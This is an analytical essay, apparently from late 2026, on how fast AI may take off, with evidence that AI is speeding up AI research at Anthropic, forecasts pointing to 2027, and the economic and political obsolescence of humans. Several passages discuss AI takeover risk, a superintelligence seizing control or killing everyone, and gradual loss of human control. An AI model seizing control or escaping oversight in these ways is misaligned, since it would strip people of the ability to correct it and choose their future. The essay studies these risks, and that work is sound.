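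Measuring jumps in years also makes it difficult to apply the results to AI. If a technology improves by 1 per cent a year, a 100-year jump makes it only 2.7 times better. If the efficiency of AI triples every year, a ten-year jump makes it 59,000 times more efficient. A discovery that made AI 100 times as efficient overnight would be worth only about four years of progress, so it wouldn't count as even a moderate jump. The study therefore gives some reason to think AI won't leap far above its own trend, but almost no reason to think the trend itself is safe.

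AI Impacts also asked whether something about human-level AI makes a jump more likely than in other technologies. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments for this "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems about right, since the chimp comparison and the missing insight show how a jump could happen but don't make one likely.

### Why the economy may show the change too late

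Christiano chose world output as a convenient indicator of how much AI was changing the world, including its effect on military power. Yudkowsky thinks it is a bad indicator. He expects the economy to go on growing by about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone. On that view, world output never doubles in four years before that happens, a conclusion he calls "massively overdetermined".

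Part of the reason is that laws and institutions hold back weaker AI. A program might drive safely for years before regulators allow it on the roads. Yudkowsky also notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that approval takes most of the remaining time, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. An AI strong enough to seize control wouldn't need anyone's approval, so regulation can delay the mild effects of AI without delaying the extreme ones.

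Output can also lag because AI starts out as such a small part of the economy. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1 per cent of output and everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. The table shows the growth of total output:

| Year | AI part triples every year | AI part grows tenfold every year |
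|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 8% | 430% |
| 5 | 16% | over 800% |
| 6 | 37% | over 800% |
| 7 | 78% | over 800% |
| 8 | 129% | over 800% |

In both columns the AI part grows at a steady rate, but total output barely changes at first and then rises sharply. With tripling, the economy completes a four-year doubling about two months before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just counts as slow. With tenfold growth, the one-year doubling is well under way before a four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano's test therefore measures how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and can't show whether AI itself improved in a jump.

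Companies also have models they haven't released, such as OpenAI's model for the Navier–Stokes problem. An unreleased model can do research inside the company without adding anything to customers' output. If companies keep their best models for their own research, outsiders will learn even less from the economy about what AI can do.

These delays matter because people could lose control before growth speeds up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several milestones that forecasters tend to conflate, including when AI takes over AI research, when it has a large physical effect, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Economic growth is a fair guide to the second, but the third could come earlier. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on world output as a warning sign, though it doesn't by itself give us reason to think that AI will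 improve in a jump.

### What has happened so far

The years up to late 2026 fit Christiano's picture of development better than Yudkowsky's. Many people used AI long before it was superhuman at most things, and each generation was recognisably an improvement on the last. No secret insight has separated useless AI from powerful AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, credits recent progress to four sources that were already known in early 2025:

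- larger first-stage training
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts
- more computing power for each answer
- better software for letting models act as agents

Progress was fast even though its sources were steady. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted for six months ahead typically took between six and 18 months.

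The economy looks much more as Yudkowsky expected. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but AI's effect on total output is still small, and world growth is nowhere near 19 per cent. This could be one of the early years in the table's first column, when growth still looks ordinary. But growth would look just as ordinary if AI were going to level off, so we can't tell from today's low growth which is happening.

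The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more gradual view than Christiano's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. They too would expect the small economic effects seen so far. But Christiano thinks gradual progress leads to superintelligence, possibly within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as a potential superintelligence.

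### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed.

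The best-known defender of a slow takeoff has not necessarily changed sides, since he never ruled out a fast one. In 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, he already gave it a probability of about one in three. That figure was for a fast takeoff at any time, whereas the new one is for superintelligence by late 2027.

Christiano concedes a good deal about timing. If superintelligence arrives within a year, the economy will look much as it did before, which he expected not to happen. The change could still count as slow by his own test, but only if output then rose gradually enough. For instance, growth would have to average about 37 per cent a year for two years before output first doubled in a single year. That could happen if companies needed years to put superintelligence to use, the kind of delay Yudkowsky's objection relies on.

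Christiano has not conceded that there will be a jump. In the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main near-term worry is that companies are automating more and more of AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour going into it. This is the gradual feedback he described in 2018, running much faster. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. When Christiano said there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth", he was talking about how orderly it would be and whether people would have to slow it down, not about the shape of a curve.

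A slow takeoff was supposed to give people time to understand AI before it became too powerful to control. Christiano no longer counts on that time. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, even if a company decided to stop, someone else could carry on with a system stolen from it.

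## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their AI development they have automated, which is the trend that worries Christiano. The figures measure quite different things, so it helps to separate four claims:

- AI use: AI does a large share of the work, such as writing code.
- Researcher productivity: people get more useful research done because of AI.
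- Faster overall progress: models improve more quickly than they used to, because of AI.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress would go on speeding up even without more staff or chips.

None of these follows from the one above it. AI could write all of a company's code without the researchers getting more done, if they spent the time they saved waiting for experiments. AI could also double the pace of progress once without making it accelerate further.

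### Code, tasks and computing power

The company figures mostly measure how much companies use AI. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day has also grown. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. "Engineer" here means anyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months.

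Anthropic has also published a graph of how far it has automated its research and development, in which the share of work led by AI rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent within months. This is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the share of code written by AI, because leading the work includes deciding what code to write. However, whether AI led a piece of work is much more a matter of judgment than whether it wrote a line of code.

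The hundredfold rise in the share of research computing power that OpenAI spends on internal coding models also measures how much the models are used. It would be the same whether their work was valuable or worthless.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold rise in code would increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding (a different β from the earlier one) and the rest on thinking, writing and running experiments. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, then under a standard economic formula research output rises by a factor of M^β. If researchers spent half their time on coding, the eightfold rise would multiply research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

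The formula treats coding and other work as moderately good substitutes, but Kwa found that this assumption hardly changes the result. If they were strong complements, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work. An eightfold rise in code would then require AI to have made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. The hours freed for other work would raise research output by about the same factor of 2.8.

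The result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. The share of time that went on coding is also a guess, and it makes a large difference:

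| Share of time once spent on coding | Research output if code is really up 8-fold | Research output if code is really up 4.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make programs they would never have written by hand, such as one that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. And some researchers may write more code just because it has become fun. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is that coding tools alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

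Even that would not make research 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research on the same chips. By this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

### When AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment to measure directly how AI affected the productivity of experienced open-source developers. It chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

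That result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the models it tested predate the first good coding agents and some of the developers had little practice with the tools. METR (2026) tried to update it and concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. But the new data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken. According to Kwa, many developers also liked working with AI too much to join a trial that would sometimes forbid it.

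The finding that has held up is the gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked. This gap is a reason for caution about every survey in which staff estimate their own gains, including the one in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

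### Faster progress can have other causes

Measuring the models themselves avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. But progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores on each of four measures and checked which best predicted the later ones. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none.

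For the three that accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. So this acceleration most likely happened because people found a better method.

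The three measures also consist largely of mathematics and programming, where this kind of training works best. WeirdML did not show the acceleration, possibly because developers had not trained models for its unusual conditions, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI itself is now speeding up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use.

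METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released. The estimates vary a good deal:

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
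| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

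METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

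The earlier switch to reasoning models may explain some of the doubling. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so more than half of METR's comparison period fell in the slower period before the change that Epoch AI identified. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate might be too high.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, among other material. So outsiders can assess the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on most of the reasoning that connects the trend to AI.

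The case is even weaker with public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from these models could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same pace before and after. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in his view, rules out that reading.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it could say publicly that the company had made redactions. But it depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of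 how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

One company preparing to sell shares described its progress more modestly in public than in private, despite having a reason to exaggerate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of its August report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the true figure was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

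The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

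AI is probably making Anthropic's models improve faster, but the public evidence doesn't establish by how much. It is compatible with a speed-up of either 1.3x or 2x, and these have rather different implications for what comes next.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast:

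1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Computing power isn't growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. They must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments stay the same, the speed-up in research labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
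3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After some months at the new pace, just keeping it up takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could do without AI.

Cotra compares this to every researcher at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because of crowding. The estimate is very uncertain but close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff have informally reported.

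It is also four times Kwa's estimate from July. If we reverse Cotra's first two steps, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, the low end of METR's range. So either AI now helps researchers much more than it did in the spring, and with much more than coding, or the true speed-up is well below two. The first explanation is quite possible, because Kwa counted only coding and the models have improved since. A randomised trial inside the company, of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose, could show which is right.

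Neither answer would mean that the acceleration sustains itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the reactor-style feedback model used earlier, that corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4, well below the self-sustaining level of 1.

But that model describes where progress settles if the loop stays the same, and AI's usefulness is changing too quickly for that to have happened. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra ECI point has recently been adding more to research than the one before, which would bring AI closer to the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that finding is redacted,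 so outsiders can't tell how METR accounted for the shortage of chips for experiments.

### What researchers and critics thought in 2025

In August and September 2025, before any of this evidence appeared, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

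They disagreed about how hard it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through many small improvements, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. One reason may be that company researchers see new models first. Another may be that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics faced pressure too, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot".

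Both optimists and sceptics tended to separate carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choosing to be harder to automate. This fits METR's later finding that AI speeds up much of the work but doesn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts on its own. Eleven of the researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One suggested that a tenfold boost to researchers would be a sign that AI could do AI research in earnest, and Cotra now sets the threshold at about the same level.

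The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations.

A few months later, El Louadi (2025) was much more skeptical in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that in the sixty years since Good there had been "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. El Louadi also argued that self-improvement experiments had stalled after a round or two of modest gains, and that people had come up with every major new design. Progress had followed smooth trends that depended on human spending, with no sign of an upward bend.

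The statement is still true if the phenomenon is an AI that keeps improving itself without people, but Good didn't expect that to happen until machines were better than people at designing machines.

The claim that there was no sign of acceleration was poorly supported even at the time. El Louadi's graph of "observed" progress shows performance predicted from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship, rather than the measured performance of actual models. The line therefore could not have bent upward because of better algorithms, whether people or AI discovered them.

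El Louadi also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so gains on any test have to shrink as models approach the top. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which was still hard in 2025, later rose steeply. The growth in spending is a better argument, since it shows that people were still using ever more resources to make progress. METR's assessment doesn't refute that, but it gives some empirical support to one part of the hypothesis, that AI makes AI research faster, so it is now hard to claim that the hypothesis has no such support.

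### Forecasts that point to 2027

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In August 2026 even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment, everyone who wrote the November update thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much.

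They used several methods, which give somewhat different dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
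| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's account of its own work. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.3 than to 2, several of the dates are too early.

The full model also has a poor record on this question. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure makes the model fit the present, but it doesn't fix whatever was wrong with it. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

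The straight-line methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. They could also overestimate it, because they assume the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those AI already does. An automated share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent within months could reach 90 per cent quite soon and then stall, and the remaining tenth of the work can hold back the rest.

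Still, people who study the subject closely were mostly too conservative about the past year, as Todd found for AI forecasts in general. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually every task and able to automate all white-collar work. That would require much more than speeding up one company's research, and the evidence so far comes mostly from well-specified tasks at Anthropic. They think the whole industry should pause before building a superhuman AI researcher, because it would be too dangerous with today's safety methods. If companies paused, the forecast would no longer apply.

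## Would humans become obsolete?

AI that could do every white-collar job better than the best human experts would have surpassed people by any ordinary standard, but people would not necessarily be obsolete. Computers have played chess better than any human for about twenty years, and fans still follow the human champions. To get from "machines surpass us" to "we are obsolete", an argument needs further premises:

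- Machines are cheap and plentiful enough to do the work, as well as able to do it.
- Customers don't care enough about having a person do the work to pay extra for it.
- Institutions let machines replace human decisions, or can't stop them.

"Obsolete" can also mean two things. Humans would be economically obsolete if production no longer depended on their work, and politically obsolete if their judgment no longer affected what happens. The first claim relies mainly on the premises about cost and preference, and the second relies on the premise about institutions. A retired shareholder is economically unnecessary but can still vote and influence how companies spend their money. By contrast, others need a forced labourer's work but ignore the labourer's opinion.

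### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Some people compare humans in a world of superhuman AI to ants in a world of humans. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin mention a hopeful version of this comparison, in which AI would still gain from trading with humans. Even a superintelligence has opportunity costs, because computing power it uses for one task isn't available for another.

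This is the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only one. If the person cooks a meal and trades it for five of the AI's reports, both sides gain, because the person gets five reports instead of one and the AI's owner gives up five instead of ten.

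So people can have useful work even if AI is better at everything, but the theory doesn't guarantee them a good wage. Suppose an hour of AI time costs $1 and an AI meal costs 10 cents. Customers who don't mind who cooks won't pay a person more than that for a meal, so a person who cooks one meal an hour earns at most 10 cents an hour.

People would earn more if AI were scarce. Suppose there are so few chips that an AI can earn $100 an hour writing reports. If it spends six minutes cooking a meal instead, its owner gives up $10, so a human cook can charge up to $10 for that meal. But earnings of $100 an hour would encourage companies to build more chips, which would push the price of AI time down toward its cost. Trade between countries is different because a rich country can't manufacture more workers.

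A wage of 10 cents an hour isn't necessarily a disaster either, because prices have also fallen. It buys one meal or ten reports, whereas an hour's work without AI would have produced one meal or one report. But people could still have work and be unable to live on it, because neither AI nor people can easily make more of some things, such as land. If data centres and power plants bid up the price of land, food ingredients and housing might cost $3 a day, while a person who cooks for ten hours earns $1.

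### Restrepo's model of work after human-level AI

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic, works out the general case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work with the help of machines. He also assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end, and that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of computing power are each paid what their contribution adds to output.

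Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Energy and food production are likely bottlenecks. Hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics is too.

In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, even work in which humans have a comparative advantage. If AI only wrote reports and left cooking to people, the number of reports would keep growing while the number of meals stayed the same, so the owners would eventually do better by having some AI cook. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and set their relative price. AI is the large country here, so the cost of a meal cooked by AI determines what human cooks can earn.

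Workers then earn the value of the computing power they save. Humans may keep doing supplementary work, but their wages can't rise without limit, because AI would take over the work once wages exceeded the cost of automating it.

As computing power grows, labour's share of total income shrinks toward zero. If H is the computing power that AI would need to match all human workers and Q is the computing power available, labour's share can't exceed H/(H + Q). This limit is 50 per cent when Q equals H and about 1 per cent when Q is 100 times H. If Q kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, it would grow from H to 100 times H in less than four years, even without an intelligence explosion.

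A shrinking share doesn't have to mean lower wages. Restrepo argues that workers as a group could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in an efficient market their total earnings outside the zone can't be lower than they would be inside it. Individual workers can still lose a great deal. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy, as in the cooking example. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both, and because wages and land income combined would still rise, although that rise wouldn't help someone who owned no land.

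Restrepo also assumes that the computing power needed for each task settles at a fixed level, which leaves out continuing progress in software. If AI kept getting more efficient at every task by the same percentage, labour's share would fall faster. But wages wouldn't have to fall, because each unit of computing power would produce more and be worth more. A software explosion could therefore make human work unimportant much sooner without making workers poorer.

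The most questionable assumption is that computing power can replace people even where customers want a human. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and suggests that enough computing power can make up for any such deficit. That is plausible for medicine, but no amount of computing power can turn a machine into a human chess champion. If people always spent 5 per cent of their income on things that only humans could provide, labour's share of income would stay at about 5 per cent however large the economy became.

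### Wages on the way there

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers wages because the workers it displaces compete for the remaining tasks. Investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making each worker more productive. If there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks get and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, and a shortage of a resource in fixed supply makes the fall worse.

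*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) plots a path, inspired by these simulations, in which the share of tasks left to people falls steadily to zero. Wages along this path grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that human work was safe.

In Restrepo's model, the transition depends on whether computing power or software is the scarcer input. If AI could do every job but chips were scarce, companies would automate the most worthwhile tasks first, workers would move gradually to others, and total wages would keep rising. If chips were plentiful but software was scarce, each breakthrough would affect a whole occupation at once. People whose work AI still couldn't do would earn a large premium until the last of their tasks was automated.

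Once labour's share of income is small, ownership of computing power matters more than either path. Someone with a share of the income from AI could live well without doing work the economy needed. Restrepo mentions paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Without such a policy, people who own nothing would have to live on labour's remaining 1 per cent.

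### How much paid work can AI do now?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

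An AI system received the brief and the files and had to complete the whole project. Three human evaluators then decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

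By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, at 41.3 per cent. That is a large improvement in thirteen months, though better models may not account for all of it. In the July test, a second AI agent acted as the client and sent poor work back for correction. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

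Whether machines are cheap enough depends partly on these budgets. If Claude Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than the average human price. With a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the cost would fall to about $360 on the same budget. A client would also have to pay someone to pick out the successes, since AI judges overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold in July. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

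Mazeika and colleagues' index also excludes physical labour, jobs that require a team, projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A system that scored 100 per cent could still be worse than people at all of these. Even desk jobs include much that the index doesn't cover. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

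Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that can do two-thirds of a job often can't replace the person doing it, because someone still has to do the rest, as with the tenth of AI research that is hard to automate.

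Mazeika and colleagues argue that the common reply to fears about automation, that people have always found new jobs, is based on machines that did only one kind of task. When electronic calculators replaced people who did calculations by hand, those people could move to work that the calculators couldn't learn. An AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have most of the general abilities that let people learn new jobs, so it could learn those jobs too. At 41.3 per cent, AI can't yet do all of that work, but the history of automation gives little assurance that people would find new jobs if it could.

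### How people could lose influence gradually

Losing their jobs might also cause people to lose their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or a plot by AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people to do the work and make the decisions, so they can't neglect human needs for long without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

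Wages give people money to spend, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend, and companies would have more reason to produce goods and services for data centres and other AI-run businesses.

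Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who loses the army's support may lose power. An automated army would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues compare automation's likely effect on taxes to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' cooperation less and often give them less say in government.

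Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them. This limited the harm it could do. If AI could create and pass on ideas without human followers, that limit would disappear. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models now imitate it after only a few lines of prompting.

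Each step could make sense to the people taking it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps AI out of its army may fall behind its neighbours. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

Using one system to correct another can also backfire. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed their taxes.

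Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI had outcompeted them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

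### Objections to gradual disempowerment

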